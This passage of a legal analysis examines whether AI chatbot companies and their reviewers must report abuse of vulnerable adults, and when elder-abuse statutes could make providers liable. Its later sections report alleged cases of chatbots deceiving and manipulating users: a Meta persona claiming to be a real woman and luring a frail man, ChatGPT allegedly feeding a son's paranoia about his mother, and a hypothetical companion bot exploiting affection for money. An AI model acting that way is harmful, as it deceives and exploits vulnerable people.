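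But the same law can support the opposite conclusion. The separate duty for banks, created in 2017, suggests, as in California, that the general duty did not already cover them. The Legislature may have included the exemption only to remove doubt. Florida's law is also ambiguous. Its list of examples names bank officers, trustees and employees but not banks, yet a section added in 2024 describes a financial institution as reporting under the universal duty.

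In Texas, the rules on corporate crime are a more serious obstacle. The Texas Legislature's *Penal Code* makes a company criminally responsible for an offence defined in another code only if a legislative purpose to make companies responsible "plainly appears". Companies are presumed responsible for strict-liability offences, which require no guilty state of mind, but failing to report is an offence only if done "knowingly", so that presumption does not apply.

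The reporting chapter does not plainly show such a purpose. It gives employers immunity for reports made by their employees, which suggests that the Legislature pictured the employee as the reporter. Texas judges must also resolve ambiguity in criminal statutes outside the Penal Code in favour of the accused (FindLaw, *Construction of Statute or Rule Involving Criminal Offense or Penalty*). A Texas prosecutor who charged an AI company with failing to report would therefore probably lose, however broad the ordinary definition of "person".

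The company could still have a duty to report even if it faced no criminal penalty, because Texas puts the duty and the offence in separate sections. The consequences of breaking that duty are unclear. In *Perry v. S.N.* (1998), the Texas Supreme Court refused to let abused children sue people merely for breaking the state's universal duty to report child abuse, partly because this would expose a very wide range of people to liability. The same year, a Florida appeals court held that a hospital's failure to report the abuse of an elderly patient gave no right to sue under the reporting statute. Neither case rules out every claim, but both make it harder for a victim's family to enforce a universal duty.

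Employees are more exposed to liability than the company. A human reviewer is a "person" however the term is read, and Texas holds individuals as responsible for what they do on a company's behalf as for what they do for themselves. If the company does have a duty to report, the employee primarily responsible for carrying it out can be criminally liable for failing to do so. The Texas rules seem to lead to a strange result, in which a contractor who reviews chats could be jailed but her employer could not even be fined.

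Legislative intent is a further objection, in every jurisdiction, to applying the duty to chatbot companies. Texas legislators were presumably thinking of neighbours, relatives and professionals who met the adult when they adopted the state's duty in 1981. Legislators still tend to think about individuals. *H.B. No. 2927*, a 2025 bill by Campos, proposed a heavier penalty for peace officers who fail to report. Courts do apply old general words to new technology, but email companies have stored descriptions of abuse for decades, and an argument that the duty covers chatbot companies would seem to make email companies offenders too.

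Supporters of the argument can answer that a chatbot provider does more with a message than an email company does. Its software interprets the message to reply, and its classifiers may flag the conversation as dangerous. This difference is real, but it bears more on what the company knows than on whether it is a "person".

### Does the company have the required belief?

The six laws differ in what a person must know, believe or suspect before they have a duty to report. Texas's "cause to believe" and Florida's "reasonable cause to suspect" seem to depend at least partly on the facts available, so a clear account of abuse might trigger the duty. France requires actual knowledge. Ireland requires knowledge or belief that an offence has taken place, so suspicion is not enough. In Texas and Florida, the criminal penalty applies only to a knowing failure to report.

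A company can know something only through the people or systems that act for it. French law attributes an offence to a company only when its governing bodies or representatives commit it on the company's behalf. Irish courts have traditionally looked for the state of mind of the people who direct the company. In either country, a junior reviewer's knowledge may not be enough, and an unread flag from a classifier is even less likely to be. How much a company must know before it has to report is a separate and larger question.

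According to Stetson University's summary of the Florida case *Walther v. McIntosh* (2013), a federal court dismissed a claim that a bankruptcy trustee had broken the reporting law, partly because the plaintiff could not show that the trustee knew of the abuse. An AI company that had never read a conversation would make the same defence.

The company might also argue that it does not know enough about the adult. A Texas report "shall include" the adult's name, age and address and the basis of the reporter's knowledge. An AI provider may have only the email address of the son in conversation B, and nothing about his mother. Florida requires these details only "to the extent possible", which better suits a reporter who has never met the family. A Texas court would probably not excuse a reviewer because she lacked one detail, but the list suggests that legislators expected reporters to know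 whom they were reporting.

A written account can also be untrue, because people use chatbots to draft fiction, rehearse arguments and test how the software responds. In Texas, it is a Class A misdemeanour to report something that the reporter knows is false or without factual foundation, and failing to report is the same grade of offence. A reviewer who honestly believes the son's account would not commit the false-reporting offence if it turned out to be a scene from a play. The possibility of fiction is therefore a reason for her to read the rest of the conversation, but a poor reason to ignore the account.

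### How far the duty reaches

A reviewer in California or Dublin could in principle commit an offence in Texas by failing to perform a duty imposed by a Texas statute. The Texas Legislature's *Penal Code* treats such an offence as committed inside Texas "regardless of the location of the actor". This rule also applies to offences in other codes unless the statute provides otherwise. In Counsel Stack's *Ralph David Thomas v. State*, a 2006 case, an appeals court cited the rule as one of two grounds for Texas jurisdiction.

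The rule establishes where an omission takes place, but not whom the duty protects. The reporting chapter does not expressly limit the duty to adults in Texas. Read literally, it could require someone in Houston to tell Texas officials about an old man in Ohio, though those officials have no power to visit him. A court would almost certainly limit the duty to adults within the state's reach. The company would then have to know where the adult is, but it often has only the user's rough location. In conversation B, the mother is presumably in the same house as her son, but a daughter writing about her father could be a thousand miles from him.

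A large AI company does business in Texas and could not easily ignore its courts, but an individual reviewer abroad could, because no state is likely to seek extradition over a misdemeanour of this kind.

Many large AI providers serve Europe through Ireland. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta all have Irish subsidiaries, and OpenAI and Google name theirs as the provider of their chatbots to users in the European Economic Area. Irish police and prosecutors can therefore deal with a company established in their own country. But not every European conversation concerns them, because the listed offence must generally be one that Irish law recognises, and Irish criminal law mostly covers acts committed in Ireland.

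France can treat an offence as committed in France if one of its elements took place there. It also has a specific rule for offences committed through an electronic network against a person who lives there. Whether a failure to report is committed "through" a network is debatable, because the company would argue that it did nothing at all, and French courts must interpret criminal statutes strictly.

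An Irish subsidiary could also invoke EU law. The e-Commerce Directive generally leaves the regulation of online services to the country where the provider is established. In 2023, in a case brought by Google Ireland, Meta's Irish company and TikTok, the EU's Court of Justice held that Austria could not impose general obligations on a whole category of online services established elsewhere in the Union. France would reply that article 434-3 is an ordinary criminal law that applies to everyone, not a regulation of online services, and that the Directive was not meant to harmonise criminal law. It is uncertain which argument would succeed, but the objection could protect a provider in Dublin even if every other element of the French offence were met.

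### Do any exceptions apply?

Promising users confidentiality would do little to excuse the company from reporting. Texas requires even lawyers and clergy to report, so a chatbot's privacy policy is unlikely to exempt its provider. In Florida, the confidentiality of medical, social or financial records under state law does not justify a failure to report. French professional secrecy protects people who receive secrets because of their position or profession, such as doctors. A general chatbot company would struggle to show that it belongs to that group, although a licensed psychologist on its staff might qualify.

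The more serious objection is that another law may forbid the disclosure. Federal privacy law restricts what some online services can reveal about their customers' communications, and it overrides conflicting state duties. Whether it covers chatbot conversations, and whether it has an exception for abuse, needs separate discussion. Irish law is more lenient because it punishes only a failure to disclose "without reasonable excuse". A company would have a good excuse if it had already passed the information to the police through another part of its group, but not if it had simply decided not to deal with such reports.

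### Locking the door in conversation B

Suppose an employee of the AI provider reads the message from the son who locks up his mother while he works. Whether the employee or the company must report it depends on where the mother lives.

In Texas, the mother qualifies by age if she is 65 or older. If she is younger, her dementia probably counts as a disability that substantially impairs her ability to protect herself. Abuse includes "unreasonable confinement" by a caretaker or family member that results in physical or emotional harm or pain. The son has not mentioned any harm. If he adds that his mother cries and bangs on the door, the reviewer has cause to believe there is abuse and must report it immediately. The reviewer probably does not have cause if he says only that she naps in there for half an hour. Neglect is another possibility, since a woman with dementia may need someone with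 her to keep her safe.

The reviewer and her employer both have immunity if she reports in good faith. The employer's criminal liability for not reporting is doubtful for the reasons above, so in practice the Texas duty falls mainly on the reviewer. It also falls on the son, because he has cause to believe that an adult is suffering abuse. The statute makes no exception for the abuser, although it denies him immunity if he reports himself. A prosecutor who relied on that duty would face an obvious objection based on the son's right not to incriminate himself.

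In France, article 434-3 covers the mother because illness leaves her unable to protect herself. For the duty to apply, the reviewer must know that someone is depriving her of necessities or ill-treating her. Repeatedly locking a confused woman in a room for a working day could well be ill-treatment, and the son's own account is about as direct as written evidence gets. A reviewer in France who believes him would be taking a serious risk by doing nothing. The company could be guilty only if someone who can represent it, such as a director or a manager with delegated authority, knew about the case and did not report it. The maximum fine for a company is €225,000, five times the maximum for an individual. An Irish subsidiary could still raise its objection under EU law.

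In Ireland, the mother is a vulnerable person if her dementia severely restricts her ability to guard against serious abuse. The Act's list of offences includes false imprisonment, which in Irish law includes intentionally restricting a person's liberty without her consent. The son's name, email address and messages could clearly help the police to prosecute him. The reviewer's duty therefore depends on whether she believes that he has committed an offence or only that he is a tired carer making a bad decision. If he says that his mother wanders into traffic and that he has nobody else to watch her, the reviewer might honestly think his conduct dangerous but not criminal, in which case she would have no duty under the Act.

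A company nevertheless has the weakest technical defences in Ireland. The provider may be an Irish company, the ordinary definition of "person" includes companies, and Irish law has no equivalent of the Texas rule that a statute must plainly show a purpose to punish companies. The provider's best defence would be that nobody senior enough knew. That defence weakens if reviewers send such cases to a manager with authority to decide for the company, as a careful company would want them to. Ireland is planning separate safeguarding legislation, but the 2012 Act already applies, and it names only the police as recipients of reports. A reviewer who thinks the son needs a home carer more than a criminal investigation cannot comply with the Act by referring him to social services.

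## Systems that place the duty on public bodies

If the son in conversation B lived in England, nobody at the chatbot company would have to report that he locks up his mother. English law requires councils to inquire but lets private people choose whether to report. Wales and Scotland add a duty to report, but only for public bodies. An AI company is more likely to become involved when an official asks for its records or a council buys its product.

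| Place | Who acts on a concern | Who must report under the safeguarding law | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | Councils | Nobody | In force since April 2015 |
| Wales | Councils | Police, health boards and other public partners | In force since April 2016 |
| Scotland | Councils | Councils, police, health boards and other named public bodies | In force since October 2008 |
| Northern Ireland | Health and social care trusts | Public bodies, GP practices and contracted care providers | Bill awaiting its next debate in November 2026 |
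| Ireland | A new safeguarding body | Certain professionals | Proposed in 2024, not yet law |
| South Australia | The state's Adult Safeguarding Unit | Nobody | Operating since October 2019 |
| Singapore | The social welfare ministry | Nobody | In force since December 2018 |

### England and Wales

Besides inquiring into individual cases, each English council must set up a safeguarding adults board, which includes the council, the police and the local health service and coordinates their work. The board must also review a case when an adult with care needs has died or suffered serious harm from suspected abuse or neglect and there is reason for concern about how the agencies worked together. Under the *Care Act 2014*, the purpose of a review is to learn lessons for future cases.

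Section 42 of the Care Act gives English councils a duty to inquire but no express power of entry and no right of unimpeded access to the adult, according to *Right of entry guidance* (2025) from SCIE, a charity that advises on social care. Ministers consulted on a power of entry in 2012 and decided against it. The Care Act also ended an old power to remove sick or infirm people from their homes if they were living in insanitary conditions. The police can still force entry to save life or limb, and courts have separate powers over people who have mental disorders or lack capacity.

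Wales uses the same three conditions as England to decide when a council must inquire, but gives its councils more help. Under *Part 7 Safeguarding* of the Social Services and Well-being (Wales) Act 2014, a council officer can ask a justice of the peace for an order to enter a home, speak to the adult in private and check whether the adult is making decisions freely. A police officer may use reasonable force to carry out the order. Section 128 requires a council's "relevant partners" to tell it when they have reasonable cause to suspect that someone is an adult at risk. These partners are public authorities such as the police and health boards, so the section does not require a chatbot company to report, even when it has the same grounds for suspicion.

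### Scotland

The *Adult Support and Protection (Scotland) Act 2007* protects people aged 16 or over who meet three conditions. They must be unable to safeguard their own well-being, property, rights or other interests. They must be at risk of harm from someone else's conduct or their own. They must also be more vulnerable to harm than other adults because of disability, mental disorder, illness or infirmity. Age alone would not qualify the woman in conversation A.

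A Scottish council must make inquiries about a person if it knows or believes that the person is an adult at risk and that it might need to intervene. The police, health boards and several other public bodies must report such adults to the council if they believe that action is needed, and must cooperate with its inquiries. Scottish ministers can add only public bodies and office-holders to this list by order, so adding a private AI company would require new legislation.

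Council officers may enter any place to carry out an inquiry, and may interview an adult there in private. The adult does not have to answer. Officers cannot use force, but a sheriff (a local judge) can grant a warrant that allows a police officer to use it.

The sheriff can also make three kinds of protection order. An assessment order lets officers take the adult elsewhere for a private interview or medical examination. A removal order lets the council move the adult to a safer place for up to seven days, and a banning order keeps another person out of the adult's home. The sheriff can make one only if the adult is being seriously harmed or is likely to be, or if there is reasonable cause to suspect this. The adult's refusal normally prevents an order unless somebody has put undue pressure on them. In conversation B, an officer could insist on visiting the mother even if the son objected,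 and could ask the sheriff for a warrant if he refused to open the door.

### Northern Ireland's bill

The Northern Ireland Assembly's *Adult Protection Bill* borrows much of the Scottish Act, including visits and protection orders. Its duty to report also covers GP practices and independent providers that public bodies contract to deliver health or social care. Unlike the Scottish Act, the Bill applies only to harm caused by another person. The Department of Health intends existing services to deal with self-neglect.

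The Northern Ireland Assembly's *Report on the Adult Protection Bill* (2026) records disagreement over the duty to report. Bodies representing doctors and GPs feared that patients with capacity would stop confiding in their doctors if a disclosure could lead to a report against their wishes. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, thought the wording left enough room for professional judgement. Some charities wanted the duty to cover everyone, although they accepted that this could produce over-cautious reports. The health trusts that would receive the reports warned about their workload.

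The doctors' objection applies at least as strongly to a chatbot, which many people may use because it is not a person who could report them. But the bill sets no penalty for failing to report. The department did not think one necessary or appropriate, though employers and professional regulators could still take action.

The health minister agreed to delay the bill's next stage until September 2026 so that members could consider the findings of a public inquiry into abuse at Muckamore Abbey Hospital. On 18 November, the Northern Ireland Assembly's *Primary Legislation* page still listed that stage as unscheduled. Even after the bill passes, the powers may not take effect at once, because the finance department approved the plan on condition that they start only when there is money for them. The estimated cost is £120.8 million over ten years. 4ni's *Call For Action On Adult Safeguarding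 Weaknesses* (2026) reports that people interviewed by criminal justice inspectors feared the start would be delayed and fragmented.

### Ireland, Australia and Singapore

Ireland may move some way towards the American model. In April 2024 its Law Reform Commission, which advises the government, published *A Regulatory Framework for Adult Safeguarding* with draft legislation. It proposed a national safeguarding body with a statutory role and powers to gain access to adults at risk. Certain professionals would have to report suspected harm to that body, but members of the public would not. A nurse who reviewed conversations for an AI company in Dublin might therefore have to report suspected harm even though her employer would not. A television investigation into nursing homes in June 2025 increased the pressure for reform, but the government has not yet enacted the proposals.

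The Australian Law Reform Commission's 2017 report, *Elder Abuse—A National Legal Response*, considered the same choice and recommended that every state and territory give an agency the duty to inquire, using a definition of an at-risk adult very close to England's. It proposed legal protection for people who reported elder abuse in good faith, rather than a general duty on professionals to report it. It favoured compulsory reporting only for aged care providers, which would have to report serious incidents, and the federal government introduced a scheme for that in 2021. Under this approach, reporting would be voluntary for a general chatbot, because its provider has not taken on the person's care.

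South Australia's Adult Safeguarding Unit works on this voluntary basis. Anyone may contact it, and it normally needs the adult's consent before it acts. It opened in October 2019 for older people and had extended its work to all vulnerable adults by October 2022. The state defines vulnerable adults to include people at risk of abuse because of social isolation or dependence on others. This unusually broad remit could include many companion chatbot users who have no disability, so a company could choose to report concerns about them to the Unit.

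Singapore's Vulnerable Adults Act 2018 covers people aged 18 or over who cannot protect themselves from abuse, neglect or self-neglect because of infirmity, disability or incapacity. Officials may enter a home, assess the adult and, in serious cases, move them to a place of safety. The Act does not require private individuals to report, but it protects those who do so in good faith.

### Demands for stored conversations

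A company with no duty to report may still have to hand over information it holds. The two main powers to require this in Britain are section 45 of the Care Act and section 10 of the Scottish Act, and the Scottish power is much better suited to an ongoing case.

Section 45 allows a safeguarding adults board to request information from any "person", a word that in English statutes normally includes a company. The board must want the information for its own functions and consider the company likely to hold something relevant. The information must also relate to the company, to one of its activities, or to someone "in respect of whom" it engages in an activity. A user's chat history seems to meet this last condition easily, since answering the user is one of the company's activities. The son's messages in conversation B would probably qualify too, even though his mother is not a user, because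 they concern him and the service the company provides to him.

If the conditions are met, the company "must comply". But the Act sets no penalty for refusing, so the board would presumably have to ask a court to order disclosure. Schwehr, a lawyer, complained that the draft guidance for the Act said "very little of value" about this apparently mandatory duty.

The board also holds the power to request information, while the council is responsible for the inquiry into a living adult. Section 45 lets the board name another recipient, so it could ask the company to send the chats straight to the council, but only to help the board do its own work. SCIE (2015) describes that work as sharing strategic information to improve local practice. A request for a dead man's conversations during a review would fit this description well, but a request to find out whether a woman is in danger now would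 be harder to justify. The board could still argue that its statutory objective is to help and protect such adults.

Section 10 of the Scottish Act has neither weakness. If a council officer knows or believes that someone is an adult at risk, she may require "any person" holding "health, financial or other records" about that adult to give her the records or copies. She can make the demand in writing, including by email. Refusing without a reasonable excuse is an offence, punishable by up to three months in prison, a fine of up to £1,000, or both. The Act expressly covers offences by companies, and a director or manager whose consent or neglect led to the refusal is also guilty.

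A company might argue that "other records" means only formal records of the same kind as medical notes and bank statements. The Northern Ireland bill uses the same phrase, and when the Northern Ireland Assembly's health committee asked what it meant, the department gave social media and text messages as examples and said the wording was deliberately flexible. That answer does not bind a Scottish court, but it is probably the closest any UK government department has come to addressing chat records in adult safeguarding. The Scottish Government's *Adult Support and Protection (Scotland) Act 2007: Code of Practice* also interprets records broadly, including those in audio, visual or other formats. Its chapter on records does not mention chatbots, and no well-known safeguarding review or coroner's report on an adult at risk has depended on records demanded from a chatbot company.

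Under the Scottish code, an officer can ask only for information relevant to the suspected harm, and should usually receive only the relevant parts of a record. For example, an officer looking into a missing bank card should not receive three years of conversations about the user's marriage. The power covers existing records, not information created to answer the request. A company would therefore have to supply saved messages, and arguably any stored safety flags or summaries, but would not have to write an assessment of the user's state of mind.

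Only a health professional may inspect health records, which are records made by or for a health professional in connection with someone's care. Conversations with a general assistant would not normally count as health records, even if they were entirely about insulin, so a social worker could read them. If a hospital provided the chatbot as part of a patient's treatment, the conversations might be health records.

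Section 10 also covers people who have never used the product, because the records need only relate to the adult at risk. An officer who believed the mother in conversation B was in danger could demand her son's messages about her.

The rules in Wales and those proposed for Northern Ireland are less demanding of companies. A Welsh safeguarding board can request information much as an English one can, but the company may decline, giving written reasons, if it considers that complying would conflict with its duties or harm its work. Under the Northern Ireland bill, a social worker would need the adult's consent before requiring a company to hand over records about her. If she refused or lacked capacity, the trust could ask a magistrates' court for an order, but only if it had reasonable cause to suspect serious harm. In Scotland, the officer makes this decision instead of a court.

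All these powers are hard to use in practice because somebody must already know about the adult, suspect that she confided in a chatbot and identify the account. In a review after her death, the board might learn about the chatbot and the account from her phone. In a live case, she would probably have to tell the officer herself, and could then simply show the officer the conversation.

The company may also be abroad. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court held that the Serious Fraud Office could not use its power to demand documents to obtain material that KBR, an American engineering company, held outside the UK. A court might treat an AI company that sells subscriptions to British users differently, because KBR had no business in the UK. But the Care Act and the Scottish Act do not mention records held overseas, and a company in California could reasonably contest a council's letter. It might also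 argue that American privacy law forbids disclosure, and a Scottish court could accept that as a reasonable excuse. Prosecution would be a last resort. Right Decisions' *Access to records*, a guide for Scottish health and care staff, advises councils to try to resolve disagreements first, through conciliation if necessary.

### Services bought by councils and health bodies

A public body that buys a chatbot can use the contract to impose a safeguarding duty that the statutes leave out. The NHS Standard Contract, which English health bodies use to buy clinical services, requires providers to protect patients from abuse, respond properly when someone discloses it, and name a safeguarding lead. An AI company that delivered a therapy service under this contract would take on those terms. A company that only licensed software to a hospital would usually sign a different contract, and the hospital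 would have to add safeguarding terms itself.

Suppose a council lends companion devices to isolated residents. Its contract with the company that supplies them could state which disclosures the company must pass on, how quickly and to whom, and whether a person or only software checks the conversations. It could also set how long the company keeps the conversations and how the council can obtain them. If the company fails to pass on a disclosure, the council can end the contract or claim damages, but nobody has committed a safeguarding offence.

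Such a contract also affects the council's own duties, because an alert that a disabled resident's carer has locked her in could be enough to trigger its duty to inquire. A council that buys a device with alerts therefore needs staff to read them, including at weekends, or it may miss a warning that it has a duty to act on. For this reason, some councils may prefer a product that sends them fewer alerts.

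Northern Ireland's bill could place a statutory duty on the contractor, since it covers independent providers commissioned to provide "health care or social care". A trust could fairly argue that a company supplying daily check-ins for frail people provides social care, but not that a supplier of scheduling software does. However, the department plans to replace this wording with references to the laws that govern particular providers. Depending on which laws are named, the change could exclude technology companies that no care regulator oversees.

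### Stopped insulin in conversation C

Public bodies in England and Scotland have different duties to the 58-year-old man who has stopped his insulin, but neither country requires a reviewer at the AI company to tell anyone about him. She may call the council or an ambulance, and UK data protection law has grounds that can allow her to share his information.

In Scotland, he may well be an adult at risk. The Act covers conduct that causes self-harm, including neglect and failures to act, so stopping insulin qualifies. His brain injury probably makes him more vulnerable than other adults. It is unclear whether he is unable to safeguard his own well-being or has decided not to. If the council believes that he is at risk and that it might need to intervene, it must inquire, and its officer may enter his home.

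The officer could also demand his chat history under section 10. It might show when he took his last dose and whether he understood what would happen without it, which would help establish whether he is unable to look after himself. But a foreign company is unlikely to answer a written demand within the few days he may have, and a visit would be quicker. In an urgent case, a justice of the peace can approve his removal without waiting for a sheriff. If the man refuses, and nobody is pressuring him, the 2007 Act does not let the council remove him, though separate legislation covers adults who lack capacity.

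In England, the council has more discretion about whether to open a safeguarding enquiry. The statutory guidance covers self-neglect, but self-neglect "may not prompt a section 42 enquiry", according to the passage quoted by Coventry City Council. The decision depends on whether the person can still protect themselves by controlling their own behaviour. Under Staffordshire County Council's *Section 5*, staff begin with an ordinary assessment of the person's care needs. If the person declines the assessment or the care and remains at risk, staff may then consider safeguarding. That order makes sense when a flat has slowly filled with rubbish, but it is far too slow for missed insulin, which needs an emergency medical response however the council classifies the case.

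If he will not open the door, section 42 does not help the council get in, but SCIE lists other routes. A magistrate can authorise entry and his removal to a place of safety if he appears to have a mental disorder, lives alone and cannot care for himself. Changes in behaviour caused by a brain injury can count as a mental disorder. The Court of Protection can make decisions for him if he lacks capacity.

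If a man dies after telling a chatbot that he has stopped taking his insulin, the safeguarding board may want to know what he said, and it could ask the company under section 45 of the Care Act 2014. But the board is required to hold a review only if there is concern about how its members, or others with relevant functions, worked together to protect him. A chatbot company probably has no such function. If only the company knew about the insulin, there may have been no joint work to criticise, and the board could choose whether to hold a review.

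## Liability under elder-abuse statutes when a chatbot harms a user

If a chatbot persuades a confused man to spend his savings or reinforces a son's delusions about his mother, the victim or the family may want to sue the provider. California's Elder Abuse and Dependent Adult Civil Protection Act is the obvious statute to test, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based in the state and plaintiffs have brought at least a dozen cases against OpenAI in California courts.

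As of December 2026, no publicly known complaint against an AI company relies on that Act or on a similar statute elsewhere, though one may exist because state court complaints are hard to search. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, plaintiffs usually combine product liability claims with negligence, and some add wrongful death or emotional distress. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) fits this pattern, and none of its seven claims is for elder or dependent adult abuse. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes a plaintiff with bipolar disorder who might count as a dependent adult if he lives in California and his condition restricts his normal activities. It is unclear whether he has made that claim.

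### What a victim can claim in California

Under Section 15610.30 of the *California Code, Welfare and Institutions Code* (FindLaw, 2025), a "person or entity" commits financial abuse by taking, obtaining or keeping an elder's property for a wrongful use, with intent to defraud, or by undue influence. Helping someone else do so also counts. A use is wrongful if the defendant knew or should have known that the conduct was likely to harm the elder. An elder can lose property through an agreement, so she may still have a claim if she clicked the "buy" button herself.

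In this part of the Act, undue influence is a way of taking property, not a separate wrong. A company that made a widower emotionally dependent on a chatbot but took nothing from him would not have committed financial abuse.

Under the Act, neglect is the negligent failure of someone who has "the care or custody" of an elder to take reasonable care. In the leading case, *Winn v. Pioneer Medical Group* (2016), Elizabeth Cox's daughters sued the outpatient doctors who had treated her for years without sending her to a vascular specialist. Cox developed gangrene, lost part of her leg and died. The Supreme Court of California held that this could not be neglect because the Act requires a "substantial caretaking or custodial relationship" with ongoing responsibility for one or more of the elder's basic needs. The daughters could still sue for ordinary malpractice.

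Plaintiffs would prefer the Act because of its remedies. If they prove neglect or physical abuse by clear and convincing evidence, and also prove recklessness, oppression, fraud or malice, they recover attorney's fees, and the victim's estate can recover for the pain she suffered before she died. In 2022 California temporarily allowed estates to recover such damages in ordinary lawsuits too, so the fees may now be the bigger advantage. A plaintiff who proves financial abuse by the ordinary civil standard can also recover fees, which makes it possible to hire a lawyer over a fairly small loss.

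### Thongbue Wongbandue and the Meta persona

Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old New Jersey resident, had had a stroke and had recently got lost walking in his own neighbourhood. Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported in August 2025 that Wongbandue had been exchanging romantic messages on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona created by Meta. Its replies assured him that it was a real woman, invited him to visit and gave him an address in New York. In March 2025 he hurried out in the dark to catch a train, fell, and injured his head and neck. He died three days later.

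Meta did not comment to Reuters on his death or explain why its chatbots could claim to be real people. It said only that the persona was not, and did not purport to be, Kendall Jenner, the celebrity whose likeness an earlier version had used. No lawsuit by his family against Meta has become public.

In *AI Companies Should be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots*, MacCarthy (2025) mentions the death while arguing that a company should be liable whenever its chatbot gives advice that would make a human liable. A woman who posed as a lover and lured a confused man to a false address might well face a claim for fraud or negligence, but probably not one under California's elder-abuse Act, even if he had lived in the state. She would have taken no property from him and had no responsibility for his care. Her invitation, though dangerous, would not be physical abuse, which under the Act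 means conduct such as assault or unreasonable restraint.

### Suzanne Adams and ChatGPT

Suzanne Adams, 83, lived in Connecticut with her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg. In August 2025 he killed her and then himself, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. First County Bank, the executor of her estate, sued in San Francisco on 11 December. Fortune (2025) reported that the defendants include Microsoft, OpenAI's business partner, and that OpenAI had withheld the full chat logs from the estate. The public allegations therefore rest partly on conversations Soelberg had posted on social media.

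Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* (2025) reports that the estate alleges ChatGPT built up the user's paranoia and directed it at his mother. When her printer blinked, ChatGPT called it a surveillance device. When he said that she and a friend had tried to poison him through his car's vents, ChatGPT treated this as part of an assassination plot. It also told him that it loved him, which the estate says further isolated him from family and friends.

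The estate claims that ChatGPT was defectively designed, that OpenAI failed to warn customers of the danger, and that the company is liable for negligence and wrongful death. It also seeks punitive damages, which in California require proof that a company's senior people were involved. This requirement adds to the importance of the allegation that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, overrode his safety team to release the GPT-4o model early. OpenAI called the deaths "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it would review the filings. It also said it was training ChatGPT to recognise distress, calm conversations and guide people towards real-world support.

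The Adams case has made little progress. The Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), an order of 3 February, coordinated it with eleven others over the estate's opposition. The order paused all twelve cases, and barred further argument over whether the claims were legally adequate, until a judge was assigned. No later ruling on the Adams claims has become public. A parallel federal suit by the son's estate is continuing, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

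OpenAI may defend itself as it has in a Florida case. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that a woman is suing over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI answers that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. The Adams estate can reply without relying on such a duty, because it alleges that the product itself made Adams's son more dangerous.

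An elder-abuse claim would have added little for Adams. California's definition of an elder covers only state residents, and she lived elsewhere. Even if she had lived there, her attacker was her son, and her estate would have needed a legal basis for holding OpenAI responsible for his violence. She was not a customer, and the company had never taken responsibility for her care.

### Paid companionship and undue influence

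Suppose a lonely 79-year-old man in California pays $20 a month for a companion chatbot. The chatbot tells him it loves him and suggests virtual gifts he can buy for it in the app. After two years he has spent $15,000, most of his savings.

To prove undue influence, the user would have to show both excessive persuasion and an unfair result. Counsel Stack's *California § 15610.70* (2026) lists isolation, emotional distress and dependency as evidence of a victim's vulnerability. The statute also lists affection and controlling the victim's contact with other people as possible tactics. The test also weighs apparent authority, which is harder to show for a chatbot persona because the examples are people such as relatives, care providers and health professionals, though the list is open-ended. A persona that posed as a nurse or a financial adviser would strengthen the user's case.

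The subscription alone would probably not be unfair, since he uses the product every day and $20 is an ordinary price for software. The gifts might be, because he gets almost nothing for them. If the persona's messages turned cold or hurt whenever he hesitated, a jury could reasonably decide that this was more than salesmanship.

Plaintiffs in other cases allege, in a memorandum to the Superior Court of California, that OpenAI fostered dependency through a memory full of intimate details, human-like mannerisms, flattery and constant availability. In one of these cases, summarised by the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), Zane Shamblin's parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to withdraw from people and that he became psychologically dependent on it before his suicide. His parents present this as a product defect. An older plaintiff who had also lost money could use the same kind of evidence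 to show undue influence. Such a plaintiff would struggle to show "isolation", which the Act also counts as abuse, because it mainly covers deliberately blocking a person's calls, mail or visitors.

Financial abuse does not always require intent. The undue influence provision does not mention intent to defraud, and the wrongful use provision covers harm that the company should have foreseen. The company would reply that software has no intentions and that nobody on its staff set out to exploit this man, which is a good answer to a charge of fraud but not necessarily to a claim under these provisions. The company also could not easily disown the persona's messages. MacCarthy points to a case in which Air Canada was held responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice about refunds.

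The provider has a better defence if it did not know that he was 79 or that he had nobody else to talk to. The provider of a general assistant could often say this honestly, but it would be less convincing from a company that advertised to isolated older people and stored two years of his messages.

Research on older users may also help show that a company should have known of a risk. Fan and colleagues list undue influence over estate planning and manipulation that exploits cognitive decline among the risks. They gave ten models 500 prompts that were risky for an older user, and the share of unsafe replies ranged from about 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77% for GPT-4.1 mini. A plaintiff could cite the study as a public warning, although newer models have replaced most of those tested. The test was also strict, since a reply failed if it gave safe advice without mentioning the age-related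 danger. It did not measure whether any chatbot had persuaded an older person to hand over money.

The most difficult objection to his claim is that the man is free to choose how he spends his money. People spend their savings on gambling, travel and much younger spouses, and safeguarding law normally does not intervene. If he knows that the persona is software and prefers its company to the money, a court that ordered a refund would replace his judgement with its own. His claim is much stronger if the persona convinced him that it was a real woman. Compliance with a companion chatbot law that requires disclosure would help the company here, but a person can know that he is talking to a machine and still be unable to refuse it.

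### Helping someone else take the money

A chatbot could also help a relative exploit an elder. For example, a nephew might ask a general assistant to draft a letter requesting the transfer of his aunt's savings to his account. Read literally, the ban on "assisting" in elder financial abuse could cover the company whose chatbot drafted the letter.

Courts have read liability for assisting financial elder abuse narrowly. In *Das v. Bank of America* (2010), discussed in Cotchett, Pitre & McCarthy's *Financial Elder Abuse*, a bank had carried out transfers for an elderly customer who was losing his money to a scam. The appeals court held that a bank providing ordinary services assists financial abuse only if it knows about the wrongdoing. Drafting letters is an ordinary service for a chatbot. The chatbot's provider would be in more difficulty if a nephew using it to draft letters wrote that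 his aunt no longer understood what she was signing, but a court would then have to decide whether a company knows what is in a conversation that only its software has processed.

### Whether a chatbot company can be a caretaker

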